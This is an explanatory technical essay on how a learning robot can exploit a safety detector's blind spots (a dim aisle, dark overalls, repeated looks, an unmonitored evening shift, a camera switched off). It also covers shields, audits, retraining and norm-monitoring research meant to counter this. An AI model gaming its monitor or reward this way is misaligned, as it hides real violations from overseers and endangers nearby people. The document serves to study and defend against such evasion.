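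According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one method of iterative calibration converges under certain conditions but doesn't guarantee coverage after each policy update, and another that adapts its thresholds during operation guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. An average of 95% would allow coverage to fail every time the robot speeds past someone, provided those occasions make up no more than 5% of the total. These papers also study people and vehicles that react to a robot, not a detector with a weak spot, so their results don't show whether the methods would work in the dim aisle.

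### Bounding the error rates in each state

Scarbro and Mangal model the detector with separate error rates for each state instead of averaging across states. They write Z(o | s) for the probability that the detector outputs o when the true state is s. Like separate miss rates for the lit and dim aisles, these probabilities stay valid when the robot changes its route, as long as s fully describes the situation.

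Engineers estimate these rates from a limited number of labelled images, so Scarbro and Mangal compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate, which contains the true rate with at least a chosen probability, whatever the sample size. If the detector misses nobody in 100 images of a state, the 95% interval for its miss rate reaches up to 3.6%. If it misses nobody in five images, the interval reaches up to 52%. The shield is therefore more cautious in rarely photographed parts of the warehouse, which gives some protection when a policy moves into them.

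All the intervals have to be correct at once. To ensure this with a probability of 95%, the engineers can divide the remaining 5% chance of error among the intervals. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs, there are 256 intervals, so each can have only a 0.02% chance of being wrong and has to be wider.

While the robot operates, the software tracks a set of beliefs instead of a single belief. At each step, it works out where the action could have led and then applies Bayes' rule, letting every error rate take any value in its interval. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the software uses linear programming to compute a simpler set B̂ that contains it. B̂ is defined by a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state.

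The shield permits action a if

min over b in B̂ of Σ_s b(s) · χ(s, a) ≥ β.

Here χ(s, a) is 1 if a shield with perfect perception would permit action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The action must be acceptable with probability at least β even under the least favourable belief.

A two-state example from the paper is easy to put into warehouse terms. Before the next image, the probability that the aisle is empty lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector is silent in an empty aisle with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and silent when a person is there with probability 0.2 to 0.4. It is now silent. The least favourable values give

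0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the most favourable give 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87. With β = 0.5, the robot may drive fast. With β = 0.6, it may not, although the aisle could be 87% likely to be empty.

The guarantee has two layers:

Pr_data[ Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ confidence level.

The inner probability is taken over runs of the system, and γ is the lowest probability that an action permitted by the perfect-perception shield keeps the system safe for one step. The outer probability is taken over the labelled data, which might by chance have produced a wrong interval. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and that the run starts in a safe state.

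The inner bound falls quickly as the run gets longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100. A guarantee of 99% over 100 steps would need β = 0.9999. A policy can also take as much risk as the threshold allows. For example, a robot rewarded for speed may drive fast whenever the worst-case probability that a person is present is just under 1 − β.

### Safe, stuck or too slow

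Scarbro and Mangal tested the interval shield on four benchmarks:

- **TaxiNet** is the taxiing task, with 16 states, 16 possible outputs, and error rates from real data on an aircraft-taxiing network.
- **Obstacle** is a grid with hidden obstacles, where 50 states share only three observations.
- **CartPole** is the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with 82 states and as many outputs.
- **Refuel** is a grid where the agent must avoid a collision and an empty tank. It has 344 states and 29 observations, none of which directly shows whether the agent has crashed or run out of fuel.

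They compared it with the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues and with two variants of their own that need less computation. One variant tracks a single belief, using the best estimate of each error rate. The other tracks 500 sampled beliefs, which may not include the worst one, so it lacks the formal guarantee. The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished, in that order. Each condition had 200 runs, and each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

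| Benchmark | Support-based | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 9 / 91 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Obstacle | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| CartPole | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | Too slow |
| Refuel | Too many supports | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 100 / 0 | Too slow |

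In CartPole, a single output nearly identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. In TaxiNet, the support-based shield found no winning support and blocked almost every run. It still failed in 9% of runs, which is odd for a method with an absolute guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal built it from the best-estimate error rates, so it may have treated errors absent from the data as impossible.

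The interval shield reduced failures in the two benchmarks where it could run, though in Obstacle this was mostly because four out of five runs got stuck. With thresholds chosen to let the most runs finish, the single-belief shield finished more runs than the interval shield, 63% against 53% in TaxiNet and 42% against 31% in Obstacle. In Refuel, a shield that used only the latest observation finished 97% of runs, failed in 3% and never got stuck, while every setting with no failures left at least 84% of runs stuck.

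Even with the interval shield, a quarter of the TaxiNet runs failed. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to images that could have come from several positions on the taxiway. As with the car that reverses past a traffic light, the shield cannot supply information that the sensor did not provide.

The interval shield is also slower. In TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 for sampled beliefs and less than 0.01 for a single belief. Some of its caution also comes from the simplified set, which lowered an action's safety score by about 0.05 on average compared with sampled beliefs.

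The advantage over a single belief is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same runs they report. In a second series of TaxiNet tests with varying confidence levels, the lowest failure rates at β = 0.9 were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for a single belief. The interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

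On the simulated taxiing images from the conformal case study, the interval shield at its safest setting failed in 32% of runs and got stuck in 46%. The conformal shield failed in only 12.5% but hardly ever finished. The paper reports 200 runs for each condition, but its confidence intervals for the interval shield fit 100 runs. The comparison assumed no distribution shift, so it does not test the interval method's main theoretical advantage.

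Scarbro and Mangal also ran a harsher test, in which an optimiser searched the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures. In TaxiNet, the interval shield's failure rate at its safest setting barely changed, at 27%, but the share of runs that finished fell from 53% to 38.5%. This search adapts the detector's errors to a fixed policy, whereas in detection avoidance the policy adapts to a fixed detector. The controllers in these tests were trained without the shield and with a penalty for failing, so they had no opportunity or incentive to learn to exploit gaps in it.

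### When one model state covers two aisles

The claim that per-state error rates stay the same when the policy changes depends on what counts as a state. For example, the engineers' model might have one state for "person nearby" and not distinguish lit aisles from dim ones. This argument is based on the definitions, and none of the experiments above tests it.

The engineers collect 2,000 images with a person in them. Of these, 1,900 come from lit aisles, where the detector misses 38 people, and 100 come from dim aisles, where it misses 40. The merged state therefore has 78 misses in 2,000 images, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 4.8%. If the trained robot then always takes the dim aisle, its real miss rate is 40%, far outside the interval. The policy has changed the error rate inside a model state, so the control-based shift between the aisles has become deployment shift in the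 model. Collecting ten times as many images from the same mix would narrow the interval around 3.9%, which is still the wrong rate for this policy.

This can change the shield's decision. Take the busy hour when a person is in the dim aisle half the time, and suppose the detector is known to be silent in 99% of images of an empty aisle. After one silent image, the worst case under each model is as follows:

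| Model | Highest miss rate allowed | Worst-case probability of a person | Fast driving at β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit and dim merged | 4.8% | 4.7% | Permitted |
| Dim aisle separate | 50% | 34% | Blocked |

The true probability of meeting someone in the aisle is 29%, but with the merged model, the shield lets the robot speed through it.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) partly addresses this problem. It divides the states into bins and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each one. Scarbro and Mangal note that this method also enlarges the probabilities to allow for variation inside a bin. If the enlarged interval for "person nearby" reaches the miss rate of the worst aisle, the policy can no longer push the miss rate above the interval by changing its route. However, the shield then treats every lit aisle like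 the dim one. In the example, it would block fast driving in lit aisles too, although the true probability of a person in an equally busy lit aisle is only 2% after one image with no detection.

Splitting the state avoids that loss but needs more labelled images and more computation. Each additional yes-or-no condition, such as dark clothing or a partly hidden body, can double the number of states. Five such conditions would turn TaxiNet's 16 states into 512, and the interval shield was already too slow for CartPole's 82 states. The engineers also need to know which conditions matter. The benchmarks already merge many situations into each state. TaxiNet, for example, divides the width of the taxiway into five bands and has no variable for lighting.

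Persistent errors remain a problem even when the model treats the dim aisle separately. The interval shield lets error rates vary from step to step, but only within their intervals. If the detector never picks up a particular worker's dark overalls, then once it has missed that worker, its miss rate for the next image is 100%, which is above the interval's upper limit of 50%. After five images in a row without a detection, the shield calculates a worst-case probability of 3.3% that someone is there and permits fast driving, although the true probability is still about 30%. A robot could therefore gain permission to speed by waiting and looking again, much as the mining robot dug repeatedly in one spot.

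The support-based shield avoids these two problems because it uses no rates. Merging the aisles or repeating a look does not affect it, as long as the model lists a miss as possible. But if the detector sometimes misses people, the shield forces slow driving almost everywhere.

### Changed sensors and deliberate manipulation

Dust on the lens changes what the detector outputs in a given state, so it causes deployment shift even if the model is perfectly detailed. Scarbro and Mangal argue that their intervals offer some protection because they already allow for rates that differ from the estimates. But the width of an interval depends on the number of images, not on how dirty a lens might get. If dust raises the miss rate in the dim aisle from 40% to 45%, an interval from 100 images (30% to 50%) still contains the new rate, but one from 10,000 images (39% to 41%) does not. Collecting more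 data before deployment therefore makes the shield less tolerant of later changes, unless the engineers deliberately widen the intervals.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness if the calibration images predate the dust. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a form of conformal prediction for planning that is more robust to such changes, including changes in road visibility. It concerns forecasts of how other road users will move, so it too would need adapting to cover people the detector misses.

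Someone who deliberately wears a jacket that defeats the detector is harder to allow for, because the miss rate for that person may be close to 100%. The interval shield handles an adversary who changes the error rates at every step, but only if the rates stay within the intervals. The support-based shield handles the jacket case if the model lists a miss as possible, however often and for whatever reason the miss happens. It does not protect against errors that the engineers thought impossible.

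The table summarises what each method's assumptions allow.

| Type of error | Support-based shield | Conformal shield | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | Withstands them if the model lists them as possible | Limits the average error rate, but can miss rare hazards | Withstands them up to the risk that β allows |
| Shift caused by the policy | Withstands it under the same condition | Needs reweighting or recalibration | Withstands shifts between model states, but not within one |
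| Changed sensor | Withstands it unless new kinds of error appear | Needs new calibration data or a robust variant | Withstands it while the new rates stay inside the intervals |
| Deliberate manipulation | Withstands it if the model lists the resulting error as possible | No protection in the standard version | Withstands it while the rates stay inside the intervals |

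## Finding undetected violations and retraining the detector

The shields that allow for perception error work only if engineers know which errors the detector makes and where. They can't learn this from the detector's log, because a missed person leaves no entry in it. They need labels from another source, covering the states that the trained robot visits.

### Where true labels come from

A simulator is the easiest place to find undetected violations, because software can compare the detector's output with the truth at every step. The software should match individual violations and not just totals, because a false alarm in one place can cancel a miss in another. If the robot commits V real violations and the detector misses U of them, the miss rate that matters for deterrence is U/V. But simulated images may lack whatever confuses the detector on the real floor, such as dark overalls against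 a dark shelf.

On the real floor, engineers can add a second sensor, such as a ceiling camera. Suppose the robot commits 1,000 violations in the dim aisle, of which its own detector catches 600 and the ceiling camera catches 800. If the two cameras fail independently, the robot's detector has caught 60% of the ceiling camera's 800, or 480, and the engineers correctly estimate a miss rate of 40%. But if both cameras tend to miss people in dark overalls, the 800 may include all 600 that the robot's detector caught. The estimate is then 200/800, or 25%. A penalty of 3 deters the robot when the miss rate is below a third, so the engineers would wrongly conclude that the penalty deters it in the dim aisle. A badge reader is less likely than a second camera to miss the same people.

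Human reviewers can label recorded trips, but they have to include trips on which the detector reported nothing. Checking only its reports would reveal false alarms but not missed violations. If 1% of the trips without reports contain a violation, reviewers have to watch 299 of them, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Reviewers see only what the recording shows, so they will also miss a worker hidden behind a stack of boxes.

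Indirect evidence can reveal some violations that a monitor doesn't observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) simulated robots that move between offices under a rule against entering an occupied one. Cameras covered only some of the corridors. If a camera records a robot leaving an office that no camera recorded it entering, the robot must have come in through an unwatched corridor, and the monitor can check whether the office was occupied at the time. With cameras in 60% of the corridors, a monitor that used only observed moves detected 55% of violations. A monitor that also reconstructed missing moves identified the exact move responsible in 71% of cases, and in another 10% it detected a violation without identifying the move.

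The same reasoning could find a missed worker in the warehouse, because if cameras have recorded someone entering the dim aisle but not leaving it, that person is still there. But Criado and Such's percentages come from robots that moved at random, and they would not hold for a robot that had learned which corridors have no cameras.

### Plotting real and detected violations together

Engineers can save the policy at intervals during training and run each saved version for, say, 1,000 trips. The numbers below are made up for a case where each aisle always has a person in it.

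| Stage | Fast, lit aisle | Fast, dim aisle | Detour | Real violations | Detected violations | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 600 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 708 | 11.5% |
| Middle | 300 | 500 | 200 | 800 | 594 | 26% |
| Late | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |

Detected violations fall by 15% from the first stage to the last, while real ones rise by 25%. This pattern is typical of detection avoidance. If the robot had learned to comply, both counts would have fallen. For example, 150 fast trips through the lit aisle and 50 through the dim one would be 200 real violations, of which the detector would catch 177, leaving the share missed at 11.5%.

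A dirty lens can also make the two curves diverge. To rule this out, engineers can run the early policy again with the current detector. If the detector still misses 11.5% of that policy's violations, the change probably came from the robot's behaviour.

### Training the same policy with different labels

The curves don't show why the robot prefers the dim aisle, which might simply be shorter. A controlled test can separate the explanations. Engineers train several copies of the robot from the same starting point, with the same camera, the same inputs to the policy and the same number of steps, and change only the source of the penalty. With the payoffs used so far and a penalty of 3, a learner that finds the best route should behave like this:

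| Source of the penalty | Best route | Real violations per trip | Violations the real detector logs per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Detour | 0 | 0 |
| The real detector | Dim aisle | 1 | 0.60 |
| An artificial detector that misses 40% in both aisles | Either aisle | 1 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| No penalty | Either aisle | 1 | 0.60 to 0.98 |

The artificial detector makes the penalty equally weak in both aisles, so the copy trained with it speeds but gains nothing by choosing the dim aisle. The copy trained without a penalty shows whether the robot favors the dim aisle for some other reason. If only the copy trained with the real detector favors that aisle, the detector's misses are very likely the cause. Learning is partly random, so each copy needs several training runs.

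Another check is to swap the lighting between the two aisles and continue training. The robot should move to the newly dark aisle if it was exploiting the detector's misses, and stay where it is if it chose its aisle for the shorter route.

The closest published comparison is between Li and colleagues' oracle agent and their agents with detectors. Every agent received true rewards, so none had an incentive to avoid detection. Li and colleagues also measured the detectors' precision and recall on 100 episodes of random behaviour, so these figures don't give the detectors' miss rates on the trained agents' behaviour.

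### Audits that raise the expected penalty

An audit checks some trips afterwards, using better labels. Suppose audits catch a share q of the violations that the detector missed, and the software then deducts the usual penalty L. The detector catches a share 1 − m of all violations and the audits catch mq, so the expected penalty is

L(1 − m + mq).

In the dim aisle, with L = 3 and m = 0.40, this is 1.8 + 1.2q. A fast trip is then worth 8.2 − 1.2q, which is less than the detour's value of 8 when q exceeds 1/6.

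More auditing is needed when the detector misses more violations. With the same payoffs, q has to exceed 1 − 1/(3m), where m is the miss rate. This threshold is 63% for a miss rate of 90%, and 67% for the evening shift, whose dark overalls the detector never picks up.

The share q depends on how many trips the auditors check and how reliably they catch missed violations on those trips. If they check 20% of trips and catch 90% of the missed violations on them, q is 18%, which is just enough to stop the robot from speeding in the dim aisle. If they catch only half, q is 10% and the robot keeps speeding.

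Engineers can compensate for rare audits by setting a larger penalty for violations that audits find. In the dim aisle, q times this penalty has to exceed 0.5, so if audits catch 1% of missed violations, the penalty has to be above 50. A larger audit penalty does less harm than raising L for everything, since a careful audit should produce few false alarms. But the robot would receive it on only one dim-aisle trip in 250, so it might take thousands of trips for the robot to learn from the penalty. The software also has to apply the penalty to the recorded trip, not to whatever the robot is doing when the audit finishes.

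### Choosing which trips to audit

Auditing the places with the most recorded violations can direct auditors to where the detector already misses few. Early in training, when the robot still speeds in both aisles, the detector reports 98% of violations in the lit aisle and 60% in the dim one. With equal traffic, the lit aisle therefore has more recorded violations, but even perfect auditing there raises the expected penalty only from 2.94 to 3.

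In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) model a related feedback loop in which a principal uses past infractions to decide where to monitor, and the monitoring determines which data the principal collects. They find that a myopic approach makes the historical data worthless. Their model concerns an environment that changes in hidden ways rather than a detector with a blind spot, but it supports reserving some audits for places where the records show no problem.

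Auditors also have limited time and equipment. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy and then checks compliance with incomplete information. In the warehouse, it would be sensible to do some audits at random everywhere and the rest where earlier random audits found violations the detector had missed. The random audits give an unbiased estimate of the undetected violations, excluding those the auditors also miss, and the targeted audits raise q where the robot currently speeds.

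### Agents that know how the monitor works

Research on norm monitoring in multi-agent systems, where many programs or robots act under shared rules, differs in what it assumes the agents know. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014), the agents are supposed to know which rules the monitor can enforce, so that they can decide rationally whether to comply.

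For each run, their monitor returns *true* if every course of events that fits its observations breaks the rule, *false* if none does, and *undefined* otherwise. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars drive at 60, 70 or 80, and a camera can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor returns *true* for a car at 80, but *undefined* for a car at 60 or 70, because the camera can't distinguish those two speeds.

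Alechina and colleagues then replace the rule with the best approximation that this camera can check perfectly, which here forbids only driving at 80. They prove that their construction never punishes an innocent driver, and that no other approximation with this property catches more violations. But a driver who knows the new rule can drive at 70 without risking punishment. Similarly, a policy trained on a faulty detector learns from its rewards to act as if the warehouse rule forbade speeding past people only where the light is good.

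*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) studies agents that may be wrong about how likely the monitor is to catch them. An agent that stops in a no-parking cell of a small grid loses 1 if the monitor catches it and gains 0.5 if not. Ignoring the small cost of moving, stopping has a positive expected reward if the chance of detection is below a third. Meneguzzi and colleagues trained agents with detection rates from 0 to 1, then moved them all to a world where the rate was 0.5. Agents used to a lower rate received less reward than they expected, so they could tell that their estimate was wrong. Agents used to a higher rate got no such signal, so they had no reason to change their behaviour.

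Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest exploiting this by enforcing a rule heavily at first and relaxing enforcement later. In the warehouse, engineers could audit heavily until the robot settles on the detour, then audit less. This is risky if the robot keeps learning, because an occasional random trip through the dim aisle could reveal that audits have become rare. Keeping the audit rate secret doesn't prevent this. *Reinforcement learning of normative monitoring intensities*, by Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning in a setting where the agent doesn't know in advance how likely the monitor is to detect violations. Engineers should therefore freeze the policy before they reduce the audits.

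*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that break rules on purpose when they benefit from it. Agents post content and also check each other's posts, and a checker earns a reward only for finding a violation. Perfect enforcement therefore can't be stable. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, and checking would take effort but never earn a reward. The checkers would then stop, and agents would benefit from bad posts again.

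A workable scheme checks only some of the posts. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent, and a bad one is worth κ > 1 if it gets through and nothing if a checker catches it. Checking a share 1 − 1/κ of posts then gives both the same expected value. The system waits until the agent has submitted a post before deciding whether to check it. If the agent had access to that decision beforehand, it would submit a bad post whenever no check was coming.

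If reviewers in the warehouse check only daytime trips, a robot with a clock can learn to speed in the evening, whatever the average value of q. Human reviewers may also become careless after weeks without finding a violation. To test for this, engineers can mix known violations into the recordings and measure what fraction the reviewers catch. They also need this fraction to estimate q.

### Retraining the detector on the policy's own images

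Instead of adding audits, engineers can retrain the detector to reduce m. With a penalty of 3, they have to bring it below a third. The trained robot helps by collecting many images from the dim aisle, where the detector needs more training data. The labels for these images have to come from an audit or another sensor, because retraining the detector on its own output would teach it to keep missing the same people.

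Retraining can also send the robot to another place where the detector misses people. Suppose the warehouse has a loading bay where the detector misses 35% of people and fast driving is also worth 10 before penalties. The bay is worth 8.05, more than the detour but less than the dim aisle's 8.2.

| Detector | Misses in dim aisle | Misses in loading bay | Robot's best route | Miss rate on that route |
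|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 35% | Dim aisle | 40% |
| Retrained on dim-aisle images | 10% | 35% | Loading bay | 35% |
| Retrained again, on images from both places | 10% | 15% | Detour | No violations |
| Retrained again, on loading-bay images only, and worse in the dim aisle | 40% | 15% | Dim aisle | 40% |

After the first round, the detector is much better in the dim aisle, but the robot still breaks the rule on every trip and the on-policy miss rate has fallen by only five percentage points. Engineers should keep the old images because, as the last row shows, the detector can otherwise lose what it learned and the robot can return to its earlier route. The process ends when the miss rate is below a third in every place where speeding benefits the robot as much, provided that no round of retraining creates a new weak spot.

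The Road Runner experiment gives some evidence that this can happen in practice, because two successive versions of its learned blocker failed at different screen positions. Retraining can't help when the camera doesn't capture what the detector needs to detect, as with the agent that reversed through red lights even though Li and colleagues updated its detector after every 32,768 steps.

Engineers also need to test each new detector on trips they did not use for training. With the Clopper–Pearson intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use, the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate stays below a third only if the detector misses at most 23 of 100 new images of people in the dim aisle. A shield built on the old detector's error rates also needs new intervals.

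Successful retraining makes the next round harder, because once the robot takes the detour, it stops collecting images of people in the dim aisle. Li and colleagues mention a similar limit for their best tracking method, which may lack training data for rare events. Engineers can collect more images without breaking any rule by driving the robot through the aisle slowly.

### Requiring evidence that the aisle is clear

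Audits and retraining still let the robot drive fast whenever the detector does not report a person. A stricter design gives the detector three outputs, *person*, *clear* and *cannot tell*, and the software penalizes fast driving unless the output is *clear*. Alechina and colleagues' monitor has a similar third output, but unlike this design, their approximation never penalizes undefined cases.

Under the old design, a robot could turn its camera towards the shelves, speed past people and still earn the full 10. The detector now returns *cannot tell* in that case and the software deducts 3, so the trip is worth 7. In the dim aisle, suppose the detector misses 40% of people, returning *cannot tell* for 30% and a false *clear* for 10%. The software then deducts 3 for 90% of people, so speeding past a person there is worth 10 − 0.9 × 3 = 7.3 on average, and the robot takes the detour. A penalty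 of 3 deters speeding as long as the detector returns a false *clear* for fewer than a third of people.

Punishing every undefined result also penalises the robot when it does nothing wrong. If the detector returns *cannot tell* on half the trips through an empty dim aisle, the robot loses an average of 1.5 per trip but still takes the aisle rather than the detour. If the share exceeds two thirds, the robot takes the detour even though the aisle is empty. The speed camera is an extreme case. It can't distinguish 60 mph from 70, so the same rule would penalise every driver who kept to the limit.

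To decide whether an aisle is clear, the software can calculate from the robot's position and camera angle how much of the floor is in view, and check whether the image is bright enough. It can also run several detectors and return *cannot tell* when they disagree, which helps only if they don't all miss the same people.

The new design also changes which error the policy can exploit. The robot no longer benefits when the detector reports nothing, but it does benefit from a false *clear*, so training may lead it to places where false *clear* answers are common. A false *clear* is probably harder to cause than a simple miss, unless the detector has learned to label every dim image *clear*.

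A related problem arises if the robot controls when the monitoring runs. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues study reinforcement learning in which the agent can't always observe its rewards, for example because it must first ask for human supervision or turn on a monitoring system. If the warehouse software recorded a penalty of zero whenever the camera was off, the robot would have a reason to leave it off. Under the positive-evidence requirement, driving fast with the camera off incurs a penalty of 3.

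### When the audit becomes another detector

An audit whose findings feed into the reward is arguably just a second detector, which the policy can learn to exploit like the first. The formula supports this, since the expected penalty L(1 − m + mq) equals L(1 − m′), where m′ = m(1 − q) is the share of violations that both the detector and the audits miss. At q = 1/6, m′ is a third, the same limit as for retraining.

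The combined detector's errors can also be concentrated in one place. Suppose audits catch 30% of the missed violations in the dim aisle on average, which lowers the value of speeding there to 7.84. If the reviewers work from the robot's own recordings and never spot anyone in one dark corner, speeding past people in that corner is still worth 8.2. The robot can learn to speed there, and the average value of q will not reveal this gap in the audits.

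Imperfect audits are still useful despite this objection, because they only have to keep m′ below a third wherever the robot can go. A ceiling camera that misses half of all people, independently of the robot's detector, would reduce m′ in the dim aisle to 20%, and speeding there would be worth 7.6. Sensors that fail for different reasons therefore help more than repeated reviews of the same images.

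Engineers should also keep one source of labels out of training and use it only to count real violations, so that the policy gets no reward for evading it. In the experiments with rubric-based rewards, a panel of language models that took no part in training revealed the growing errors of the weak judge used in training. Such a check doesn't deter violations, so it has to run alongside the audits that affect the reward.

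Even a separate check becomes less reliable if engineers use it repeatedly to choose between policies. Suppose they train 20 robots that all break the rule, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. There is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one passes, and the engineers would then deploy it. They can reduce this risk by testing the chosen robot again on new trips, preferably with a sensor they have not used before.
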